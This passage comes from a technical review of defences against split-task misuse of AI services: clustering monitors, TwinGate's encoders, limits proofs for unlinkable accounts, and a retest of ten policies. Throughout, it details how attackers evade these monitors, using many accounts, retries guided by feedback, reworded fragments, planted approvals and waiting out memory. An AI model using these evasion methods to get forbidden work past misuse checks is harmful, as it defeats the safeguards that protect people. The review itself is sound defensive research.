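A cluster has enough evidence if its $k$ highest scores add up to more than one threshold and each of them is also above a second, lower one. If $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score in the buffer, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, the condition is

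$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(k)} > \theta_{\text{sum}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{(k)} > \theta_{\text{min}}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 5 and the thresholds are 2 and 0.3. Five conversations scoring 0.45 each, from five accounts, would trigger a review, although none of them would on its own. One conversation scoring 0.9 and four scoring 0.1 each would not trigger one. Brown and colleagues set the real thresholds on separate data.

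The accumulation unit is therefore a cluster of similar requests. The system has to distinguish sessions, because it looks for suspicious work that recurs in several of them, but it doesn't have to link accounts that belong to the same person.

These monitors work only if each piece still carries a trace of the purpose. Brown and colleagues argue that the parts of an attack share subtle features that come from its objective, and that embeddings capture them. That is plausible for hacking, where even a small step may mention an odd file or an exposed service. The salary leak would probably go undetected, as it would with a running suspicion score, because each of its requests scores close to zero.

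### Why few requests pay for the second model

The monitor has to decide while the user waits, so its cost per request matters as much as its accuracy. Brown and colleagues give the cost as

$$T_t = O(1) + O(dM_t + M_t \log M_t) + q_t C_{\text{cc}}.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ describes how the work grows, ignoring constant factors. The first term is the standard monitor's computation, which doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. The second term is the search, in which the system compares a vector of $d$ entries with $M_t$ centroids and sorts the results. In the last term, $C_{\text{cc}}$ is the second model's computation, and $q_t$ is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 if not.

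Comparing a new request with clusters of earlier conversations takes less computation than comparing it with every conversation. In an invented example with vectors of 1,000 entries, 100,000 earlier conversations and 1,000 clusters, comparing the request with the cluster centroids takes a million multiplications, while comparing it with every conversation takes 100 million. Rebuilding all the clusters from scratch by comparing every pair of conversations takes about five trillion. A provider can do that occasionally, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that groups conversations after they have taken place, but not while a user waits for an answer.

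The second model costs more to run because it reads many conversations at once. But if it costs 20 times as much as the standard monitor and only 1% of requests need it, it adds 20% to the average cost of monitoring a request. In the experiments, about 99% of requests were delayed for about as long as they would be with the standard monitor.

The remaining 1% is unlikely to be a random sample of users. Requests go to the second model because they look suspicious or resemble other suspicious requests, so professional security testers would probably wait more often than anyone else.

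### Results with 10 and 100 times as much harmless traffic

In the test, one model split hacking exercises among agents in separate accounts, and no agent knew the whole exercise. The researchers treated the exercises as forbidden and ordinary software work as allowed. They then hid the attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, taken from records of coding agents and web tasks. They did this for 50 exercises and repeated it five times with new harmless conversations.

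Both the standard monitor and the clustering monitor used GPT-4.1 mini. A monitor catches an attack if it refuses at least one of the attack's harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
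| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering helps in every comparison. To catch 85% of attacks amid heavy traffic, the standard monitor has to interrupt twice as many harmless conversations.

The standard monitor does surprisingly well for a check that supposedly can't see a split task. One reason is that it gets many chances to catch each attack, like a team of sub-agents that can each refuse. If each of 15 requests has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is just over 50%. This only works if the pieces look at least slightly suspicious. If they were as ordinary as those in DecompBench, both monitors would have much less evidence of an attack.

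The clustering monitor also catches attacks sooner. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, its slowest detections took 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. The claim that it detects attacks about 30% earlier is based on this difference. However, the measurement treats a missed attack as one caught at the very end, and the clustering monitor caught 85.0% of attacks while the standard monitor caught 68.3%. Part of the measured gain in speed therefore comes from the clustering monitor's higher recall.

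According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the monitors ran at different false positive rates in light and heavy traffic, but it would be expected because larger clusters contain more false alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations score above the lower threshold by chance, and a review needs five such entries. A cluster of 100 harmless conversations has one on average, while a cluster of 1,000 has ten, enough to trigger a review even though it contains no attack. The provider then has to pay for more reviews or raise the thresholds, which also makes real attacks harder to catch.

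A large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Even in this test, a rate of 1.47% meant about 400 interrupted conversations out of 27,200. The harmless traffic was also fairly easy to tell apart from hacking. A security firm that checks its own systems all day would produce conversations much more like the attacks, and TurnGate's results showed how much such similarity hurts a monitor's performance.

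### Two months of red teaming

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and could start over with a clean memory at any time. They made more than 100,000 attempts, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

Brown and colleagues found two weaknesses. First, when the parts of an attack used different vocabulary, the embedding model could spread them over neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster gathered enough evidence in time. They responded by assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. Second, doubtful but harmless entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the top entries.

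The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions in which someone tried to plant false approvals in the text that the second model reads. The 18% it missed matter more than they would in a monitor for single sessions, because the buffers are shared and text planted by one account could affect the decision on another account's request.

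The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, in which someone tries to talk a model into a forbidden answer within one conversation. People who attempt this tend to reuse what nearly worked, even under a new user name, so variants of the same attempt end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material from other sessions accumulated. More material from the same conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

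This may overstate what the monitor would catch in practice. Six people who make 100,000 attempts are bound to repeat themselves, but an attacker who runs one operation and leaves would give the monitor much less to cluster. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### TwinGate's two encoders

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a harsher setting, in which the provider has no reliable account names, sessions or network addresses, and everybody's requests arrive mixed together in one long stream. The system makes its decisions by comparing embeddings, without a language model to read the evidence.

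TwinGate uses two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector. It trains one to place fragments of the same harmful purpose close together, because the parts of a split task may be about quite different subjects and an ordinary embedding can't link them. It leaves the other "frozen", or unchanged, so that encoder still measures whether two texts mean the same thing.

To train the first encoder, the researchers built a collection of 3.62 million requests. It contains 603,842 harmless requests that stand alone, the fragments of 250,625 harmless tasks, and the fragments of 8,681 harmful ones. The same three models split the harmless and the harmful tasks, so the encoder couldn't learn to tell them apart by the splitter's style instead of by their purpose. The researchers kept a harmful task only if the combined answers to its fragments were harmful and usable. They set aside a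 tenth of the tasks, with all their fragments, for testing.

During training, the encoder gets a batch of requests and turns each one into a vector $z$. For a harmful request $i$ and another request $p$ that serves the same harmful purpose, let

$$w_{ip} = \frac{e^{\langle z_i, z_p \rangle / \tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\langle z_i, z_j \rangle / \tau}}.$$

The numerator is large when $i$ lies close to $p$, and the denominator adds up how close $i$ is to everything else in the batch, including $p$. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss for $i$ is the average of $-\log w_{ip}$ over all such $p$, and training reduces the average loss of the harmful requests in the batch.

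Suppose the batch contains only one related fragment and one harmless request, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.9 to the fragment and 0.3 to the harmless request, the loss is about 0.002. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 6, and training adjusts the vectors to reduce it.

Only harmful requests can be $i$, so harmless ones push harmful fragments away but never attract each other. The researchers call this asymmetric contrastive learning. If harmless requests also attracted each other, the encoder would squeeze varied ordinary requests into tight groups, some of them close to the harmful ones. Performance collapsed in a test with a symmetric version.

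The training data also includes each harmful task in its original, unsplit form. Two fragments of a task may have almost nothing in common, but each shares something with the whole task, so both move towards it and end up near each other. Leaving out the unsplit tasks made the results substantially worse. The test stream doesn't contain them, since a real attacker wouldn't send the whole task.

### How a request inherits an earlier decision

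In use, TwinGate stores both vectors of every request together with the decision it made. For a new request, the frozen encoder produces a vector $s_t$ and the trained one produces $z_t$. The first comparison finds the most similar earlier request in meaning:

$$m_{\text{sem}} = \max_{j < t} \, (s_t \cdot s_j).$$

If $m_{\text{sem}}$ is above a threshold, the two requests are practically the same, and the new one inherits the earlier decision, whatever it was. Otherwise TwinGate makes the same comparison with the trained encoder:

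$$m_{\text{int}} = \max_{j < t} \, (z_t \cdot z_j).$$

If this is above a second threshold, it blocks the request, and if not, it lets the request through.

The first step protects harmless users. Thousands of people ask for much the same thing every day, and the trained encoder would place their requests so close together that they would look like fragments of one attack. Because these requests are nearly identical in meaning, TwinGate applies its decision on the first one to all the others, and that decision is normally to allow it.

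The same step would let the salary leak through. People have already asked for the staff directory, for salaries by staff number, and for a folder to be sent to a contractor. If TwinGate allowed those requests, it would also allow each part of the leak without passing it to the trained encoder. The step also spreads mistakes, because once TwinGate has wrongly blocked a harmless request, it blocks everyone who later asks for the same thing.

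In the second step, a single close neighbour is enough to block a request. The researchers also tried requiring two or three:

| Close neighbours required | Harmful tasks caught | Average position of the first blocked fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When the monitor compares each fragment with one neighbour, an attacker gets one or two answers on average before the first block. The first fragment nearly always gets through because the monitor has nothing to compare it with yet.

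### Recall, false positives and the size of the memory

On the test data, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful tasks, meaning it blocked at least one fragment of each, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. A window monitor modelled on Yueh-Han and colleagues' design had nearly 100 times as many false positives at the same recall, but they built their design for one user's session. In a mixed stream, other users' requests fill the window, so the comparison mostly confirms that this kind of monitor needs each session's requests kept separate.

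If split tasks were as rare as in the earlier example, more than 95% of blocks would still be wrong at a false positive rate of 0.2%. The rate may also rise as the memory grows, because a new request could accidentally match any stored one. If the test stream held no more than a tenth of the data, or about 362,000 requests, a memory of six million would be about 16 times as large, and accidental matches could rise from 0.2% to around 3% at the same thresholds. This rough estimate treats matches as independent, and the frozen encoder would prevent some accidental matches. A provider could make the thresholds stricter, but would then catch fewer attacks.

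A single graphics processor in the test can hold six million requests. The full TwinGate system, with four processors and a history of one million requests, handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and 99 percent of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Systems built on models with about seven billion parameters handled roughly 200 per second on the same hardware. TwinGate's encoders have about 400 million parameters each, so they can finish while the main model is still reading the request, and the user may not notice any delay.

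At 1,000 requests per second, a memory that holds six million requests fills up in 100 minutes. An attacker could wait until the system deletes earlier requests to make room. The researchers therefore merge similar old entries instead of deleting them, and they keep a merged entry for longer if new requests match it. In a test with the fragments of each task spread as far apart as possible, a memory a quarter the size of the traffic worked almost as well as an unlimited one, but performance dropped sharply below 15%. At a quarter of the traffic, six million entries would cover nearly seven hours, and a provider could extend that by adding processors. Attackers might still wait longer, since GTG-1002's operators kept notes so that they could resume after a break.

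### TwinGate against an attacker who adapts

A live test used an automated attacker that splits a harmful task and changes its approach when something fails. It succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Its success rate against TwinGate rose to 16% when it also reworded its fragments, and reached only 18% even when it had a copy of the trained encoder to work against. Further attempts barely raised any of these figures.

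This result is better than it looks from the 76% recall alone. The researchers explain that the attacker's failed attempts also stay in memory, so each one gives later fragments more neighbours to match. TurnGate lacked this advantage because earlier blocks on other routes didn't affect its decision.

An attacker might also fill the same memory with requests designed to make TwinGate block other users' future requests. In a test of this attack, the attacker knew both the system and the future harmless requests, and the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

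They also offer two mathematical arguments for why adapting is hard. If TwinGate blocks any fragment within an angle $r$ of an earlier one, and all the useful fragments of a task lie within an angle $R$ of its centre, only a limited number can fit without touching:

$$n_{\max} \le \left( \frac{2R}{r} \right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of directions in which the fragments can vary. With $R$ at twice $r$, this allows 16 fragments if $D$ is 2, but about a million if $D$ is 10, so it rules out very little unless $D$ is small.

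The other argument is about how hard it is to find fragments that fit together. If each earlier fragment rules out a share $\gamma$ of the remaining candidates, finding the $i$-th one takes about $1/(1-\gamma)^{i-1}$ tries. The sixth fragment then takes 32 tries if $\gamma$ is one half, and fewer than two if it is one tenth. Both arguments are weak without measured values for $D$ and $\gamma$, and the live test is the stronger evidence.

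### Grouping people who have nothing to do with each other

| | Brown and colleagues' monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Tells sessions apart, but needn't know who owns them | None |
| Work for every request | A language model's score, an embedding, and a comparison with the centroids | Two small encoders and a search through stored requests |
| Extra work | A second language model for a small share of requests | None |
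| What it stores | Centroids and the text of suspicious conversations | Two vectors and a decision for every request |
| What decides | A language model that reads the evidence | A similarity threshold |

TwinGate is faster than the clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues, but the published figures don't show which is more accurate. TwinGate's much lower false positive rate is per request, while Brown and colleagues report theirs per conversation. If TwinGate wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests, independently of each other, about 2% of harmless conversations with ten requests would contain a wrong block, which is within the range of the clustering monitor's rates. The two systems were also tested on different attacks and different harmless traffic.

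When the clustering monitor groups two unrelated users together, its second model can correct the mistake. That model reads what each of them did and may find that one is repairing a web server while the other is studying for an exam. The mistake then uses some computation and causes a short delay. But if the second model wrongly concludes that the users are working together, it refuses one person's request partly because of what strangers did. It also reads strangers' conversations to reach that decision, which a provider's customers may not expect or accept.

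TwinGate decides whether to block a request from the match alone. It doesn't use one user's words as evidence against another, but no model checks whether the match makes sense, and a wrongly blocked user is given no reason to dispute. Sun and colleagues later retested adapted versions of both designs in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Both blocked almost nothing when false blocks were kept within tight limits. TwinGate settings that exceeded the limit for unrelated traffic blocked 43–63% of that traffic.

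## What no monitor can learn when accounts cannot be linked

The cluster monitor and TwinGate both use the text of requests to group related ones. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues asked how well any such monitor could do against an attacker whose accounts the provider can't link. They imagine an ideal monitor that has unlimited computing power, everyone's full request history and perfect information about what each answer enables a person to do, and lacks only a record of who ends up with the answers.

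A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can tie together, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is the person or people who can combine a set of answers, such as one person with five accounts or five people with a shared folder. The two often don't match. An attacker can spread one coalition's requests over many accounts, and an office may use a single account for unrelated work.

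A matched control is a harmless request for the same capability as one piece of an attack. In the salary leak, the analyst who needs salaries by staff number for a budget makes such a request. A monitor that tries to stop the leak is most likely to block people like this analyst by mistake.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose one account asks the office agent for names by staff number, and another asks for salaries. In one case, the same person controls both accounts and joins the lists at home. In the other, the accounts belong to two employees who have never met, one updating the phone directory and the other drafting a budget. The wording, accounts, times and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

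The monitor's first decision can depend only on the first request, the information that came with it and any random numbers the monitor draws. With the same random numbers, it makes the same decision in both worlds. The history is still identical when the second request arrives, so the second decision is the same too, and so on for any number of requests. If the monitor allows both requests, the result is a leak in the first world, while in the second, two employees get what they asked for.

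Let $O$ be everything the provider can observe, and let $Y$ be 1 if some coalition obtains all the pieces of a forbidden task and 0 otherwise. The two worlds have the same $O$ but a different $Y$, so no calculation on $O$ can determine $Y$. Sun and colleagues call this non-identification. A monitor that blocks everything prevents the leak but still can't distinguish the two worlds.

More analysis of the same record doesn't change this. Embeddings, summaries and suspicion scores are all computed from the requests, so they are the same in both worlds, as are the draft answers that TurnGate reads. A draft can show how much an answer reveals, and a filter can then remove part of it, but the draft contains no evidence about who will combine the answer with which other information.

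A monitor can still be useful despite the proof, because one of the two possible worlds may be more likely than the other. If nine out of ten such pairs of accounts belonged to a thief, a monitor could block them all and usually be right. How well a monitor can do therefore depends on how closely the attacker's requests resemble harmless ones.

### The price of stopping one piece

Sun and colleagues first consider an attacker who plans every request in advance and doesn't retry after a block. They assume "role exchangeability", which means that, given everything the monitor can observe, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that capability. If eleven people ask for salaries by staff number and one is the attacker, the monitor has a one in eleven chance of identifying the attacker.

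Let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched controls for piece $i$ of task $h$. Stopping one necessary piece stops the task, so the monitor should choose the piece that the fewest harmless users want. Let $d_h$ be that smallest number, and let $D$ be the sum of $d_h$ over all forbidden tasks. If the monitor blocks $B$ matched controls per attack campaign on average, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

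$$\text{ASR}_1(B) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

Suppose the salary leak is the only forbidden task. In one week, 40 harmless users ask for names, 10 ask for salaries and 200 ask the agent to mail a folder. A monitor that refuses every salary request stops the leak and turns away the fewest harmless users, so $D$ is 10. If it instead tosses a coin at the start of the week and refuses all salary requests only on heads, it turns away five harmless users on average, and the leak succeeds half the time.

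No rule does better than a coin toss, because under role exchangeability a monitor that blocks the attacker's request with probability one half must also block each matched control with probability one half. Applying the rule to another piece would only affect more people. If there are several forbidden tasks, the monitor should use one coin toss for all of them, because separate tosses would give an attacker who tries every task a better chance of getting at least one through.

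The formula also assumes that each task can be completed in only one way and that no two tasks share a piece. Sharing helps the defender because one block can disrupt several tasks. In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every task meant blocking 17.54% of matched controls when tasks shared no pieces, and 13.41% when they shared 80% of the pieces.

### Why regular users make defence possible

Role exchangeability fails if harmless users are recognisable. Suppose the same four people in the finance department request salaries every month, and the attacker's request comes from a new account. A monitor can allow requests from those four and block the new account. It will sometimes block a new analyst, but it will block few harmless requests if most of them come from regular users.

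Sun and colleagues study a simple version of this rule. For one chosen piece of each task, the monitor blocks the first request from any group it hasn't seen before. Let $d$ be the share of matched controls that the monitor blocks when the rule is always on. If the monitor applies the rule in only some campaigns and so blocks a share $\beta$ of matched controls overall, the attack success rate is $1 - \beta/d$, or zero if $\beta$ is at least $d$.

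$d$ depends heavily on the identities under which harmless users appear to the provider. For the same tasks and requests in the data, $d$ is about 0.80% if harmless requests for each capability come from one stable group, and 17.54% if every harmless user appears under a new identity. At 0.80%, a provider willing to block 1% of matched controls could stop every attacker who never retries.

Between these extremes, Sun and colleagues sampled 800 random ways to assign harmless users to groups. With 1% of matched controls blocked, the median attack success rate was 80.24%. It was below 36% in the best 5% of samples and above 90% in the worst 5%. A provider would have to study its own users to find out where it falls in that range.

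### What retries change

A blocked attacker can try again, perhaps from another account. Harmless users also retry, so a monitor can keep the attacker out only by repeatedly refusing the same harmless people. Let $R$ be the number of attempts anyone makes before giving up, and let $x$ be the share of campaigns the monitor disrupts. At best, the monitor refuses a share $dx$ of matched users $R$ times each and lets the others through on the first attempt.

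For each matched user, the service then receives $1 + (R-1)dx$ requests on average, of which it blocks $Rdx$. The share of matched requests that it blocks is therefore

$$\beta = \frac{Rdx}{1 + (R-1)dx}.$$

Solving for $x$ and subtracting it from 1 gives the lowest attack success rate under retries:

$$\text{ASR}_R(\beta) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,\{R - (R-1)\beta\}}\right\}.$$

In this formula, $d$ is the sum, over all tasks, of the share of matched users who want that task's cheapest piece. The proof requires role exchangeability to hold after every block, so that a retry reveals nothing about who is retrying. It also requires a steady flow of harmless traffic.

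With $d = 0.0506$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the attack success rate for one attempt is $1 - 0.01/0.0506$, or 80.2%. For two attempts, the denominator is $0.0506 \times 1.99 = 0.1007$, and the rate is 90.1%. For sixteen, the denominator is $0.0506 \times 15.85 = 0.802$, and the rate is 98.75%. The table also applies this formula to the two extremes.

| How harmless users appear | $d$ | One attempt | Two attempts | Sixteen attempts |
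|---|---|---|---|---|
| In stable, recognisable groups | 0.80% | 0% | 37.1% | 92.1% |
| In the median random grouping | 5.06% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 98.75% |
| Always under a new identity | 17.54% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 99.6% |

Even with stable groups, the monitor's advantage is nearly gone after sixteen attempts, although it stopped every attack when there was only one attempt. To keep the attack success rate at zero, the monitor would have to block about 11% of matched requests.

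This increase depends on counting blocked requests. If a provider instead counts people who never get an answer, and $f$ is their share among matched users, the formula becomes $\max\{0, 1 - f/d\}$, which does not depend on $R$. With $f$ at 1% and $d$ at 5.06%, the attack success rate stays at 80.2% however often the attacker tries. The rate rises to 98.75% under a 1% limit on blocked requests because the monitor can then turn away only 0.063% of people at sixteen attempts. If the limit applied to people instead, stable groups would keep their advantage, as long as the attacker can't get an account that looks established.

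Feedback is a bigger problem for the monitor. After each decision, the attacker knows what got through, but the monitor gets no sign of whether it blocked a thief or an analyst. Let $r_i$ be the chance that piece $i$ gets through in one attempt, using the best approach the attacker has found. With $R$ independent attempts per piece, the attack succeeds with probability

$$V_R = \prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right].$$

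With three pieces and an $r_i$ of 0.6 for each, trying each piece once obtains all three 21.6% of the time, and allowing four tries per piece raises this to 92.5%. Only a monitor that always blocks some necessary piece can prevent this, and under role exchangeability it then blocks everyone else who wants that piece. The formula assumes that the monitor is in the same state for every attempt, so it doesn't cover a monitor that becomes stricter after each block.

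In a simulation, an attacker saw only whether each of its own requests was allowed or blocked. It used Thompson sampling, a standard method that favors the most promising options while still trying others. Its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who stuck to one approach.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test existing defences, Sun and colleagues generated 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks and used nine of them to develop the procedure. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused the whole task, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and the service's answers to the separate pieces combined into a working program. Of the remaining 491 tasks, 262 met all three conditions.

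A model then rewrote each attack request for a harmless setting. The rewritten request became a matched control only if the service's answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attack request. The main collection has 91 tasks, split into 365 pieces, or "operations", with at least ten matched controls for each piece and 11,393 in total. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests served as unrelated traffic.

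For each operation, the researchers also rotated which request counted as the attacker's, without changing anything the monitor could see. This prevented a defence from succeeding by recognising the style of the original attack requests.

Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers chose thresholds on separate tasks, then tested the policies on 20 task families similar to those tasks and on 11 families that had not been used to develop any defence. The table gives results for one attempt, in percent. All policies stayed within the 0.5% cap on unrelated traffic.

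| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched controls blocked | Attacks that succeed, new families | Matched controls blocked, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-based filter on single requests | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Guard model on single requests | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cluster monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Session monitor | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
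| Judge that also reads descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Judge that reads a neutral record of earlier requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ledger with estimated capabilities | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Ledger with perfect knowledge of capabilities | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

Of the policies that stayed within both caps on the familiar families, the adapted session monitor did best, but it stopped only 2.4% of attacks. On the new families, its threshold was far too strict and blocked nearly two thirds of matched controls. Better thresholds wouldn't have solved this. Even with thresholds chosen after the results were known, the best practical policy let through 96.3% of attacks at the 1% cap and 60.3% at a 10% cap.

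The ledger with perfect knowledge is the most informative case because it makes no errors about what a request provides. When one ledger covers all traffic, it blocks the last missing piece of each task for everyone. No attack succeeds, but more than a fifth of matched controls fail. When each linkable group has its own ledger and the attacker uses a new account for every piece, no ledger holds more than one piece, and every attack succeeds. A reference policy with a record of who combines the answers stops every attack and blocks no harmless requests.

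Results also depended on how many harmless users wanted the same things as the attackers. On the new families, with about 11.6 matched controls per attack request, every policy within the caps let through at least 99.4% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one matched control per attack request, 39.8% of attacks got past the session monitor on the first attempt and 84.2% within five.

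### How far the results reach

The rotation makes roles exchangeable by design, so the results can't show whether they are exchangeable in real traffic. The matched controls are rewritten attack requests, and real users who want the same capability might phrase their requests quite differently. Public collections of conversations don't record who shares answers outside the service or which accounts belong to one person, so nobody outside a provider can say how many real attackers look like harmless users.

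Even the constructed requests differed in an unintended way, because every matched control began with the same 162 characters, which none of the original attack requests contained. A word-based score could use this difference to separate the two kinds almost perfectly. After the researchers deleted the background text that these characters introduced, the separation fell to about chance.

The existing defences also ran under poor conditions. The four policies with a language-model judge used a two-billion-parameter model that received only the first 400 characters of each request. For nearly all matched controls, that excerpt contained only background text. Even with that text removed, the cluster monitor's judge gave almost every request the same score. The session monitor processed related requests from all traffic, although it was designed for one user's session.

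TwinGate's encoders read only 64 tokens, or 3.5–4.9% of each request. With a longer window and other repairs, TwinGate could tell pieces of a forbidden task from unrelated traffic fairly well, but it still blocked nothing within the caps. Nearly every request, whether from the attacker or a harmless user, had an almost identical neighbour in the memory. These failures are weak evidence of how the original systems would perform on traffic that suits them. The formulas and the perfect ledger support the conclusion much better than these failures do.

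The tasks all come from one field, synthetic cybersecurity programming, and the service ran on DeepSeek models, which their provider can change at any time. The test set is also small, with 11 new families.

The cap on matched controls deserves its own scrutiny, because a provider may care more about harmless traffic as a whole. If a share $\pi$ of harmless requests are matched controls, and a policy blocks a share $m$ of those and a share $b$ of the rest, it blocks

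$$\pi m + (1-\pi)b$$

of all harmless requests. In one of the test streams, $\pi$ was only 0.061%. At that share, a perfect ledger that blocks 25.5% of matched controls and nothing else would affect 0.016% of harmless requests, far less than an ordinary filter does. Sun and colleagues object that rare matched requests make an expensive policy look cheap. For a capability that could cause mass harm, though, a provider might accept that a quarter of its few legitimate users have to apply for access another way. It would first have to list the forbidden tasks in advance and recognise every piece, as the perfect ledger does by design.

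### Why the original results were better

The favourable studies either let the monitor link the requests or test it against harmless users who want other things.

| Defence | What connects the pieces | Harmless traffic in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Session monitor | One session | Other split tasks with harmless goals |
| Suspicion buffer | One user's history | Harmless requests mixed in |
| Cluster monitor | Similar suspicious text | General coding and web tasks |
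| TwinGate | A learned trace of shared purpose | General requests and harmless split tasks |
| Retest by Sun and colleagues | Nothing reliable | Requests for the same capabilities |

Like the suspicion buffer, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) assumes that the provider knows which requests come from the same user. It presents a practical system that identifies which capabilities from an expert-written list the user obtained in each session and adds them to the user's permanent record. The system flags the user once the record covers a set fraction of some attack.

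This suits the salary leak if one user makes all the requests. The names and the salaries would each leave a mark, even if the requests looked innocent. Repeated requests and unrelated work add no marks, so an attacker can't hide the leak by padding it with them. But marks never disappear, so a busy harmless user might collect a suspicious set over several years. Isak and Dressman explicitly leave the case of attackers with several accounts to future work.

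The cluster monitor works without linked accounts, but only if the attack's pieces repeatedly leave related evidence. Brown and colleagues say it "does not solve" distributed misuse. If few harmless users want any of the attack's pieces, as was probably true of their test traffic, $D$ is small, and a strong defence is possible under the formula with little disruption to harmless users.

The same applies to TwinGate, which Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao helped develop before they worked on the limits paper. In its original test, more attempts barely helped the attacker, but that doesn't contradict the retry formula. A memory of blocked requests is useful when only attackers send similar requests. If analysts send the same requests, the memory catches theirs too.

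### A related test on real conversations

In October 2026, Snigdha Khilar, an independent researcher, tested the problem of unlinked accounts on real traffic in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. The paper covers a different kind of misuse, distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a cheaper model on them. Khilar hid distillation campaigns among users from the public chat collection WildChat, taking one week's users at a time.

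One of Khilar's results, similar to the argument from matched controls, limits how often a monitor can detect a campaign. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. The monitor can then detect the campaign with probability at most $\alpha/\pi$. If $\alpha$ is 1% and such a group appears in 10% of weeks, the monitor catches at most 10% of campaigns.

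The monitor still detected simple campaigns, which sent questions from a public dataset through 50 accounts, in 86–100% of the weeks that Khilar had set aside for the final test, with about 2% false alarms. But those 50 accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts it monitored. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive. They would make up 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. The monitor also couldn't distinguish copying from testing. Harmless groups that ran a standard set of maths questions from several accounts set it off in about 80% of weeks.

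A split task should be harder to find than the campaigns. They sent about 1,640 requests a week, so even a slight difference from normal traffic could become detectable over time. The salary leak takes only three requests and may be over in an afternoon.

### What would give the monitor a chance

Reliable identity checks bring linkable groups closer to access coalitions, and even imperfect checks can help. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96–100% of the full set. However, its thresholds were chosen on the test data, and it was given the campaign's size. Khilar also cites Anthropic's report of a distillation operation with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Attackers can evidently obtain accounts in large numbers, but Anthropic must have linked these well enough to count them. Identity checks take away some of users' privacy, may exclude people without the right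 documents, and don't stop two verified people from sharing answers.

If new accounts are expensive, an attacker has to pay for retries and fresh identities. The price would have to be high, because split tasks don't need many accounts. In Sun and colleagues' test on new families, attackers who could make up to five attempts per piece used an average of 3.5 to 5.4 accounts per campaign, depending on the defence. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, the highest of these averages comes to about $110 per campaign. Limiting how many requests a new account can send would do little to stop an attacker who sends only one from each.

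Scoped authorisation limits a capability to a role or a particular job. If only the payroll team can retrieve salaries by staff number, the attacker needs someone on that team, and a second ordinary account doesn't help. The monitor no longer has to infer who is asking and why, but a legitimate analyst outside the team has to request access.

A provider can also control what happens to the answers, by running generated code only in a sealed test environment or by keeping sensitive results on its own systems and checking them before they leave. This breaks the assumption that the attacker can combine answers out of sight. A public chat service loses that control as soon as it displays an answer, but the firm in the salary example keeps it because its agent saves both lists to the firm's own workspace.

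## Controlling data and permissions instead of judging intent

In the salary example, the firm's rule is that nobody may send salaries with names attached outside the firm, even for a good reason. To enforce it, a program has to check what a message contains and where it is going, which is much easier than working out why somebody wants to send it. Scoped authorisation restricts who may fetch each list, whereas the methods below restrict which data may be combined.

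### The Chinese Wall

The computer security paper *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (David Brewer and Michael Nash, 1989) modelled a rule of this kind from the financial industry, where analysts advise competing companies. An analyst who has seen one bank's confidential plans must not then read a rival's.

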